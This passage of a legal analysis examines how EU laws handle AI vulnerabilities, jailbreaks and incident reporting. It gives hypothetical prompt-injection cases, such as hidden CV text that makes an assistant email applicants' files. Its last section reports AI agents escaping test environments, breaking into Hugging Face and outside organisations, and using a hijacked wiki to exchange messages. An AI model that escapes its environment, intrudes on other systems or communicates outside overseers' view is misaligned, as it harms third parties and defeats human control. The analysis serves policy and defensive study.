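If Larkspur adds a better filter in April, its final report will already be a month old, and the Act does not clearly require a second one. The CSIRT could therefore know about the emergency measure but never learn whether Larkspur fixed the cause.

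### Whether the Act's definition reaches jailbreaks

Under the Act, a vulnerability is a "weakness, susceptibility or flaw" in a product that a cyber threat can exploit. The definition of "cyber threat" comes from the EU's Cybersecurity Act of 2019. It covers any event or action that could harm information systems, their users or other people.

Read literally, this could include jailbreaks. A model whose safeguards can be bypassed with clever wording is susceptible to it, and instructions for a weapon could harm other people. The recitals also mention "AI specific vulnerabilities such as data poisoning or adversarial attacks", but only in explaining how the Act applies to systems that the EU's AI Act classes as high-risk.

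The rest of the Act supports a narrower reading. It measures cybersecurity risk by the harm an incident could cause, and its technical requirements are mostly about protecting data, controlling access and keeping products working. The recitals leave other safety risks to other laws. They also describe attacks on AI as attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to change how a system behaves, which fits prompt injection better than it fits a user who gets their own chatbot to swear.

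Even if a jailbreak counted as a vulnerability, vendors would rarely have to report it. The reporting duty applies only when someone exploits a vulnerability without the system owner's permission. Someone who jailbreaks a model stored on their own phone owns the system and has given permission. It is less clear whether the duty covers a jailbreak on the vendor's servers, because the vendor owns them and its terms probably forbid the attempt. However, the recitals describe an exploited vulnerability as one that has led to a security breach, and getting a model to give a forbidden answer does not usually involve a breach.

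The narrower reading is therefore more convincing. A jailbreak is a vulnerability under the Act if it reveals another customer's data or takes control of a tool, but probably not if it only produces forbidden text. The CVE Program's rules give a similar result. This reading would also be more practical, since the vendor of a popular AI app might otherwise have to send ENISA an early warning every day.

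From December 2027, vendors may not release a product with known exploitable vulnerabilities. This rule is also hard to apply to prompt injection, because every developer knows that language models can mistake text for instructions. A very strict authority could conclude that nobody may sell an AI assistant that reads email. A vulnerability counts as "exploitable" if an attacker could use it effectively under practical conditions, and the vendor applies the requirement on the basis of a risk assessment. A vendor could therefore argue that the weakness is not exploitable in its product if the assistant cannot send anything without the user's approval. This argument would be much harder to make for an assistant that acts alone, especially after a finder had shown that an attack worked.

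According to the draft guidance, the Commission might later publish more about how the Cyber Resilience Act relates to the AI Act. A few worked examples about language models would help AI vendors, who currently have to reason from rules written for all kinds of software.

### Collecting unpatched flaws in one place

The main objection to early reporting is that it creates a valuable target for attackers. Vendors have to describe exploited vulnerabilities within three days, often before a fix exists. The descriptions go to a central platform and to CSIRTs across the EU. If criminals or a foreign intelligence service broke into the platform, they could learn about weaknesses in many products at once.

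Individual recipients could also leak reports. Suppose ENISA and 27 national CSIRTs receive each report, and each recipient has a one in a thousand chance of leaking it. This figure is invented, and the calculation assumes that leaks are independent. The chance that a given report leaks is then about 2.8%, and the chance of at least one leak over 100 reports is about 94%.

The Act requires reports only about vulnerabilities that attackers already use, which is the best answer to this objection. A leak would still help other attackers, but the vulnerability is no longer completely secret. Vendors also don't have to include an exploit. The early warning can contain very little, and the 72-hour notification needs only general information. A vendor can mark the information as sensitive, and the CSIRT can consider this when deciding whether to delay sharing it.

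ENISA must protect the platform and tell the Commission and the CSIRTs about any security incident that affects it. Procedures for vulnerabilities without a fix must allow access only to people who need the information. ENISA may add a reported vulnerability to the EU's public database only with the vendor's agreement and after a fix or mitigation is available. By September 2028 the Commission must report on how well the platform works and how delays in sharing have affected it.

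These safeguards are better suited to conventional software than to prompt injection. An attacker who reads a general description of a memory error still has to find the faulty code and write an exploit. But a description such as "hidden text in a shared document makes the assistant email files" may be enough for an attacker to start experimenting. The danger also lasts longer if the vendor can only reduce the attack's success rate. AI vendors should therefore keep their early descriptions short and ask for restricted sharing when an attack works on several companies' products.

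### Penalties, standards and the December 2027 deadline

A vendor that breaks the rules on vulnerability handling or reporting can be fined up to €15 million or 2.5% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The percentage gives the higher limit for companies with a turnover above €600 million, so a company with a turnover of €4 billion could be fined up to €100 million. A vendor that supplies misleading information to the authorities can be fined up to €5 million or 1% of turnover. Authorities can also order a vendor to withdraw or recall a product.

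Small companies are exempt from fines for missing the 24-hour deadline, but not for missing the later ones. The article on fines applies only from December 2027, so it is unclear what a vendor that failed to report an attack before then would have to pay.

The remaining duties apply to products placed on the market from 11 December 2027, and to older products that are substantially modified from that date. The Commission's draft guidance treats all copies of a downloadable program as placed on the market when the vendor first offers that version. A simple AI app released in November 2027 might therefore avoid most of the Act as long as it changed very little, but few AI products stay the same for long. Each robot is placed on the market separately, so a robot sold in 2028 must comply even if its design is older.

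Vendors can prove compliance more easily by following European standards. Once the EU has listed a standard in its Official Journal, authorities presume that a product that meets the standard also meets the legal requirements it covers. The Commission has asked for about 41 standards. According to the revised timetable from July 2026 on cyberresilienceact.eu, the standards on secure development and vulnerability handling were due by 31 October 2026, those for particular types of product by 31 December 2026, and the remaining general ones by 30 October 2027. The last group would arrive only six weeks before the Act applies in full. Delays would hurt makers of home assistants and talking toys most, because without the standards they must pay an outside body to assess their products.

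## What the AI Act, NIS2 and product liability law add

The Cyber Resilience Act leaves out most web-only AI services and provides no compensation for people harmed by a flaw. Three other EU laws partly fill these gaps. The AI Act regulates AI systems and models according to the danger they pose. The NIS2 Directive sets security duties for important services, and the new Product Liability Directive sets out when the maker of a defective product must pay for damage. Each EU country writes the two directives into its own law, so some details vary.

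Together, these laws require a lot of reporting after something has gone wrong, but do much less for a finder who wants to report a flaw beforehand.

### Cybersecurity duties in the AI Act

Article 15 of the AI Act covers "high-risk" AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or AI used as a safety component of a medical device. These systems must resist attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to change their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities (European Commission, *Article 15*). The article names data poisoning, tampering with pre-trained components, adversarial examples and attacks on confidentiality. For example, a vendor of hiring software has to plan for an applicant hiding an instruction in their CV to rank it first, even if nobody has tried it yet.

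The article sets no limit on how often an attack may succeed. Vendors must state their system's accuracy in the instructions for use, but not how often known attacks work. The Commission must encourage benchmarks for accuracy and robustness, which might eventually provide a number. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal shortcomings in these rules and in those for general-purpose models, and notes that earlier research paid little attention to either set of rules.

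In July 2026 the EU gave vendors more time to prepare by postponing the rules for high-risk systems in an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI. Article 15 now applies from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as hiring software, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15*. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the official text of the Omnibus, attributes the delay partly to late technical standards and to countries being slow to set up the bodies that check compliance.

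Article 55 has applied since 2 August 2025, and the Omnibus did not postpone it. The article covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning the most capable models, whose failures could affect the whole EU market. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* requires the developers of these models to test them against attacks, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and provide adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. The European Commission's *General FAQ* confirms that these duties also apply to open-source models with systemic risk.

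Much of the AI Act's cybersecurity duty aims to prevent theft of model weights, but one of the Act's recitals also mentions "circumvention of safety measures". A universal jailbreak that helps people make weapons could therefore matter under Article 55, even though it is probably not a vulnerability under the Cyber Resilience Act. If so, the developer would have to assess and reduce the risk, but would not have to publish an advisory or reply to whoever found the jailbreak.

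### Why incident reports do not replace disclosure

Article 73 requires vendors of high-risk systems to report serious incidents. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act, gives the current definition. A serious incident is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of four results:

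- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU legal obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

All four are harms that have already happened, whereas a vulnerability may not have harmed anyone yet. Suppose a finder shows that hidden text can make a medical assistant recommend ten times the correct dose, but no patient has received that dose. The vendor has a dangerous vulnerability but no serious incident to report. If the assistant makes the same mistake without any attacker and a patient dies, that is a serious incident, even though there may be no vulnerability.

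*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) uses a wider definition of an incident that includes near misses, or events that could have caused harm. This definition would bring incident reporting closer to vulnerability disclosure, but it would produce many more reports. The Business Software Alliance (BSA), an industry group, wants reporting to focus on serious harms (*EU*, 2025).

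The reports also differ in who receives them and why. In its draft guidance on Article 73, the European Commission (2025) lists the aims as spotting harmful patterns early, holding vendors accountable, letting authorities act in time and making AI more transparent. These are good reasons to inform an authority, but the vendor does not have to tell other companies that use the same model, agree on an embargo or publish how the failure happened.

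Vendors must normally report an incident within 15 days of becoming aware of it. The deadline is 10 days for a death and two days for a disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement. Vendors can submit an incomplete first report if they need to do so to meet the deadline. They usually report to the market surveillance authority, the national body that checks products, in the country where the incident occurred. Since the Omnibus, a company that develops both the model and the system built on it generally reports to the Commission's AI Office instead.

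Until vendors have informed the authorities, they also may not investigate in a way that alters the system and could affect a later search for the cause. This could conflict with an urgent repair. A company that replaces a hosted model overnight may stop the attacks but lose the version that investigators need. It should keep a copy of the old model, its settings and its logs, or switch off the affected feature while it informs the authorities.

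Article 73 probably has little practical effect before December 2027. It applies only to high-risk systems, and the European Parliament's *Text adopted by Parliament, 1st reading/single reading* (2026) gives that date for the start of obligations on stand-alone high-risk systems. A European Commission page about the draft guidance says Article 73 starts in August 2026, but the page is older than the Omnibus.

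### No general channel for outside finders

Articles 15, 55 and 73 of the AI Act do not require a vendor to give outside finders a way to report flaws. A vendor could test its own system thoroughly, satisfy Article 15 and still have no public email address for these reports.

Two other articles look more promising but help only some people. Under Article 85, anyone with grounds to think that a company has broken the Act can complain to a market surveillance authority. Showing that an attack works does not by itself provide those grounds. The authority must take the complaint into account, but Article 85 doesn't require anyone to discuss a fix or a publication date with the finder.

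Article 87 of the AI Act gives people who report infringements the protection of the EU's whistleblower directive. The directive covers people who learned about a breach through their work, such as employees and contractors. A student who tests a public chatbot at home would not normally qualify, while a security consultant hired by the vendor would have a much better case.

The Act comes closest to requiring vendors to act on outsiders' reports in its ban on AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people who have not consented. The Omnibus added this ban, which began to apply on 2 December 2026. It covers systems built for this purpose, and also general image generators if such output is foreseeable and reproducible and the vendor has not taken reasonable measures to prevent it. Those measures include correcting observed or reported misuse, including ways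 around the safeguards.

This gives a jailbreak report some legal force. Once a finder has shown how to get around an image generator's safeguards, the vendor can't easily argue that the problem was unforeseeable. The recitals mention reporting methods as something a vendor might provide, but do not require a particular one. They also recognise red-teaming (attacking a system to test it) as a possible defence for handling child abuse material. But this defence depends on national law, so a finder should not assume that it protects them.

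### The Code of Practice

The voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, goes further than the Act on outside research. Developers that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the Act, and others must do so by adequate alternative means. Its Safety and Security chapter is for models with systemic risk.

Under the chapter, signatories should give enough independent evaluators free access to their most capable models after release. This includes versions with fewer safeguards, because an evaluator can't measure what a model can do if it refuses every request. Models that are at least as safe as one that has already been through the process are exempt. Signatories also have to look for qualified outside evaluators before release, again with exceptions.

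The chapter also contains a safe harbour. Signatories promise no "legal or technical retaliation" against these evaluators for testing models or publishing what they find, so companies should not sue evaluators or suspend their accounts for this work. In return, evaluators must not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse personal data, endanger the public or use their findings as a threat. They must also follow the company's disclosure procedure, which cannot delay publication by more than 30 business days unless a longer delay is exceptionally necessary, for example because publication would materially increase a systemic risk.

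This promise comes close to what Longpre and colleagues asked for in 2024, but it covers a smaller group, independent external evaluators. It is unclear whether someone who finds a jailbreak with an ordinary account counts as one. Anthropic signed the Code, but participants in its jailbreak bounty need permission to publish. Anthropic could argue that they are bounty hunters under a contract rather than independent evaluators, or that methods for making biological weapons fall under the exception. The first argument would be weaker if a participant had the skills and independence that the Code expects of an evaluator.

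For ordinary security problems, the chapter's security measures include bug bounties and secure channels for third parties, though signatories can choose other measures that achieve the same goals. The chapter also suggests anonymous reporting channels as one way to monitor a model after its release. A developer that signs the Code therefore has good reason to accept reports from outsiders, but the Code does not give finders a right to a reply.

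The Code fills in the Act's vague deadline for incidents involving these models, which is "without undue delay". The time for the first report depends on the harm:

| Incident in which the model was involved | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the weights | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
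| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or infringement of fundamental-rights law | 15 days |

The period starts when the signatory learns that its model was involved. The signatory must then send an update at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The five-day category matters because the Act's definition of a serious incident does not mention cybersecurity breaches, so under the Act alone a developer could argue that a hack caused none of the four listed harms.

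By August 2025, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and a number of smaller companies had signed the Code. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Meta must still comply with Article 55 for any model with systemic risk, but it has not made the Code's promises to evaluators.

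### NIS2 and the European Vulnerability Database

Article 12 of the NIS2 Directive requires each EU country to name one of its CSIRTs as coordinator for vulnerability disclosure. Either the finder or the vendor can ask it to step in. Its tasks include negotiating the disclosure timetable and managing cases that involve several organisations. It must accept anonymous reports and keep the finder's identity secret. If a flaw could seriously affect organisations in more than one country, the national coordinators work together.

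For AI, NIS2 has one clear advantage over the Cyber Resilience Act, because its definition of a vulnerability covers weaknesses in services as well as products, and so includes those in a chatbot whether people use it in an app or a browser. Someone who found the leak in Wren before Larkspur had an app could have asked the Dutch coordinator to contact the company. But the coordinator cannot make Larkspur repair anything, and it may have few people who can judge a report about a model's behaviour. A jailbreak that only produces forbidden text also fits the NIS2 definition as badly as it fits the one in the Cyber Resilience Act.

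The same article requires ENISA to run a European Vulnerability Database, which opened in May 2025. Each record describes a vulnerability, its severity, the affected products or services and any patch. If there is no patch, the record can include guidance on reducing the danger, which suits prompt injection. The database gives its records their own identifiers and links them to CVE IDs.

Registration is voluntary, and the European database is for publicly known vulnerabilities, so it is not a place to send a confidential report. It also draws heavily on the CVE list, so an AI flaw that never gets a CVE ID will probably be missing from it unless a CSIRT or vendor adds it. A second catalogue makes Europe less dependent on the CVE programme, which the US government funds, but it does not settle which AI failures belong in a catalogue.

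NIS2 also places duties on some AI companies directly. The directive covers cloud providers, data centres, search engines and many other services, mostly those with at least 50 staff or more than roughly €10 million in turnover. It does not list AI services as a category, but a company that rents out computing power for running models is probably a cloud provider. A company that sells an AI assistant as online software is often one too, because the directive's recitals count software as a service as cloud computing. The directive probably does not cover a small firm with a free chatbot.

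Covered companies must manage their security risks, including through "vulnerability handling and disclosure". A 2024 implementing regulation specifically requires cloud providers to have a vulnerability disclosure procedure that follows their country's policy. For a web-only assistant, this may be the nearest equivalent to the disclosure policy that the Cyber Resilience Act requires for apps. The requirement is less exact, since it does not include a public contact for finders or five years of free security updates.

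These companies must also report significant incidents to their national CSIRT or another authority, with an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report within a month of that notification. For a cloud provider, an incident is significant if a suspected malicious act has compromised customers' data, even if few customers are affected. A prompt injection attack that steals files could easily qualify, though a finder's harmless demonstration with two test accounts would not.

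### Liability for missing security updates

The new Product Liability Directive covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Older products remain under the 1985 rules. The new directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product, whether people download it or use it online. It therefore covers web-only chatbots that the Cyber Resilience Act leaves out. Free and open-source software is exempt unless someone supplies it as part of a business.

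Liability is strict, so an injured person has to prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but not that the vendor was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The court takes cybersecurity requirements into account where they affect safety.

Makers can normally avoid liability by showing that a product was probably not defective when they sold it. The directive removes this defence if the defect comes from a missing software update that was necessary to keep the product safe and was within the maker's control. Suppose a company sells a household robot in 2027. In March 2028 a finder reports that a printed sign can make the robot ignore people in its path, and the company does nothing. If somebody uses such a sign in October and the robot breaks a visitor's leg,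 the company cannot avoid liability by proving that nobody knew about this kind of attack when it sold the robot.

The result may be different if the company released a working update and the owner refused to install it, because the company did not control the installation. A vendor that hosts its own model can rarely make this argument. The directive also does not let a court reduce the vendor's liability just because a third party exploited the flaw.

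The directive makes vendors liable if the lack of an update causes death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property, or the destruction or corruption of data that people do not use for work, though it does not itself require vendors to provide updates. Only individuals can claim. A leak of private information is not enough by itself, so Wren's users would have no claim under this directive for the leaked titles, though they could still have rights under data protection law. They might have a claim under the directive if hidden text had made Wren delete their family photographs.

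Courts will also have to decide when a partial repair is good enough. If a filter reduces an attack's success rate from 60% to 5%, the vendor has provided an update, but the product may still be less safe than people are entitled to expect. For a robot that can injure someone, 5% is probably too high. The directive gives no figure, and courts could reasonably disagree about a less dangerous product.

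A finder's report could become evidence in such a case. A court can order the vendor to disclose relevant documents if the claimant presents a plausible case, and can presume that the product was defective if the vendor refuses. It can also presume a defect if the product fails to meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of damage the claimant suffered. A vendor that ignored its duties under the Cyber Resilience Act could therefore find it harder to defend a claim for compensation.

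Under strict liability, a vendor gains little by ignoring vulnerability reports, because it has to pay for a defect even if it did not know about it. This gives companies little reason to avoid written records of known dangers, as Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect they do. A vendor can defend itself by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect at the time, though some countries may exclude this defence. The test is the state of scientific and technical knowledge, not what the vendor knew. Once an outsider has found a flaw, the defence is difficult to use for anything that happens later, so the vendor's best protection is to repair the flaw.

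### One flaw under each law

Suppose that in January 2028 Larkspur sells a version of Wren that helps employers rank job applicants, both as an app and on the web. Hidden text in one CV makes Wren email the other applicants' files to a stranger. Hiring software is high-risk under the AI Act, and the app brings the product under the Cyber Resilience Act. While only the finder and Larkspur know about the flaw, none of these laws requires Larkspur to report it to an authority. The table shows what changes after an attack.

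| Law | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber Resilience Act | Larkspur learns that an attacker has used the flaw | 24 hours, then 72 hours, then a final report | Dutch CSIRT and ENISA |
| AI Act, Article 73 | The leak breaches EU law that protects fundamental rights, or causes another listed harm | Normally 15 days | Market surveillance authority where the incident occurred |
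| AI Act, Article 55 | Tern has systemic risk and was involved in a serious incident | Without undue delay; 5 or 15 days under the Code | AI Office, which hears from Tern's maker |
| NIS2 | Larkspur is a covered cloud provider and the incident is significant | 24 hours, then 72 hours, then one month | National CSIRT or other authority |
| Product Liability Directive | An individual suffers injury or other covered damage | No report; the person normally has three years to claim | The vendor, and a court if it does not pay |

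Article 73 is the least certain. The applicants' right to data protection is a fundamental right, but the Act does not specify how serious an infringement must be to require a report. Larkspur might reasonably report a leak of hundreds of CVs and hesitate over a leak of one job title. The deadline in the row for Tern's maker is similarly uncertain, because under the Code it depends on whether the leak was a serious cybersecurity breach or only an infringement of rights.

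The General Data Protection Regulation would probably require another report. An employer that controls applicants' data must normally notify its data protection authority of a breach within 72 hours, and Larkspur would have to inform the employer without undue delay. Wren's email could therefore lead to reports by three companies to at least four kinds of authority.

### Duplicated duties and gaps

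Article 12 of the Cyber Resilience Act removes one source of duplication with the AI Act. A high-risk AI system is presumed to meet the cybersecurity requirements in Article 15 of the AI Act if the product has the security features that the Cyber Resilience Act requires, the vendor handles vulnerabilities as that Act requires, and the vendor shows in its declaration of conformity that the product reaches the level of protection set by Article 15. In this declaration, the vendor takes responsibility for the product's compliance.

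The presumption covers only cybersecurity, so the vendor must still prove that the system is accurate and robust. Complying with Article 15 of the AI Act does not create a presumption of compliance with the Cyber Resilience Act, because Article 15 does not require a disclosure policy or a public contact. The AI Act's rules for hiring software and similar systems also start nine days before the Cyber Resilience Act applies in full.

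Vendors get less relief from reporting duties. Under Article 73, some vendors that have equivalent reporting duties under other laws need to report only breaches of fundamental rights. The article does not name the equivalent laws. The Cyber Resilience Act probably does not qualify, because its reporting duty depends on an attack or a security incident and would not cover a death caused by an ordinary malfunction. The Business Software Alliance has asked for incident reporting that fits existing laws. This is sensible, because the engineers who rewrite the same report for different laws are often the people who should be repairing the product.

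The missing duties are a more serious problem for finders. Hiring software that runs only in a browser has to meet Article 15, but nobody has to give outsiders a way to report its flaws unless NIS2 or the Code applies. A small company with a web-only chatbot may have no such duty under any of these laws. No law requires the first vendor told of a transferable flaw to warn every other affected vendor. Jailbreaks matter under Article 55 and the ban on abusive images, but a vendor can ignore reports about most other subjects and smaller models without breaking a disclosure rule.

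### The Commission's inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

The first major test of the AI Act's rules for large models concerns incidents that companies disclosed themselves. In July 2026 OpenAI announced that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models. It also told the AI Office about the incident. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI had seen models escaping in late May and let the evaluation continue. Anthropic disclosed that a Claude model had reached the internet during tests and gained access to three outside organisations.

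Both companies gave the AI Office documents voluntarily. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said without naming the companies that such requests covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how people use models. The Commission was investigating both companies by mid-October, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026).

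The Commission could open formal investigations in December or January, according to a Bloomberg report of 4 December described in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). A Commission spokesperson would confirm only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies. The Commission could fine a company up to 3% of annual sales if it found that the company had broken the rules.

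The legal basis is uncertain. The AI Act excludes research, testing and development before a model or system goes on the market, and lawyers have argued that this covers both incidents. The exclusion does not apply to testing "in real world conditions", but an accidental escape does not clearly count as such testing. However, Article 55 requires developers to assess and reduce risks that may stem from a model's development, which would make little sense if everything before release were exempt. The exclusion also does not cover tests on a model that is already on the market. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents might count as failures of risk assessment during internal research. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face incident but that similar incidents in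 future may escape the duty.

The possible investigations could discourage openness. OpenAI and Anthropic told the public what had happened, and now face requests for documents, legal costs and perhaps fines. A competitor that had a similar incident and kept quiet faces none of this. Other companies might therefore describe an escape as a minor testing problem, or keep fewer records of it. The executives who make these choices also decide whether to publish vulnerabilities, so companies could start disclosing fewer of those too.

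But the Commission would be investigating the break-ins, not the announcements. If reporting gave a company immunity, a careless company could avoid any penalty by promptly reporting each attack by its agents. Reporting serious incidents is also a legal duty, and the Commission has tried to make it less threatening. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission does not consider a report an admission of wrongdoing.

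Silence is also risky because outsiders may discover the incident anyway. In September 2026 independent researchers revealed that OpenAI's agents had targeted RubyGems, an online repository of software packages, and had apparently tried to exploit a recently discovered vulnerability. OpenAI said that its agents had done harmless tasks there and that it could not confirm the attempted exploit. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reported that OpenAI had sent the AI Office no formal report, and suggested that the company might be interpreting "serious incident" narrowly. OpenAI then faced questions about the incident and its silence.

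Another incident shows how hard it is for outsiders to check compliance. OpenAI's agents had taken over a disused German wiki and used it to exchange messages. Euractiv wrote that OpenAI had not reported this, but The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* says that the Commission confirmed receiving a report and would not reveal when. Without that date, outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI met the duty to report without undue delay.

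So far there is little sign that official attention has made OpenAI more secretive. After the Commission warned companies in early September to take incident reports seriously, OpenAI disclosed more cases of unexpected behaviour and announced an internal process for faster reporting. This is weak evidence, since OpenAI was also under pressure from journalists and its own staff, and nobody can count the incidents companies have kept secret.

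The reply to the deterrence argument is stronger for serious incidents than for near misses and vulnerabilities, which companies can often legally keep secret. EU aviation law addresses a similar problem by generally barring proceedings over unintentional breaches that authorities learn of only through a safety report, with exceptions for gross misconduct. The AI Act has no equivalent for developers of general-purpose models. When authorities set most other fines under the Act, they must consider whether the company itself reported the infringement, but the article on fines for these developers does not mention self-reporting. The Commission could still announce that it will reduce fines for companies that report promptly and completely, which would reward openness without excusing the reported conduct.
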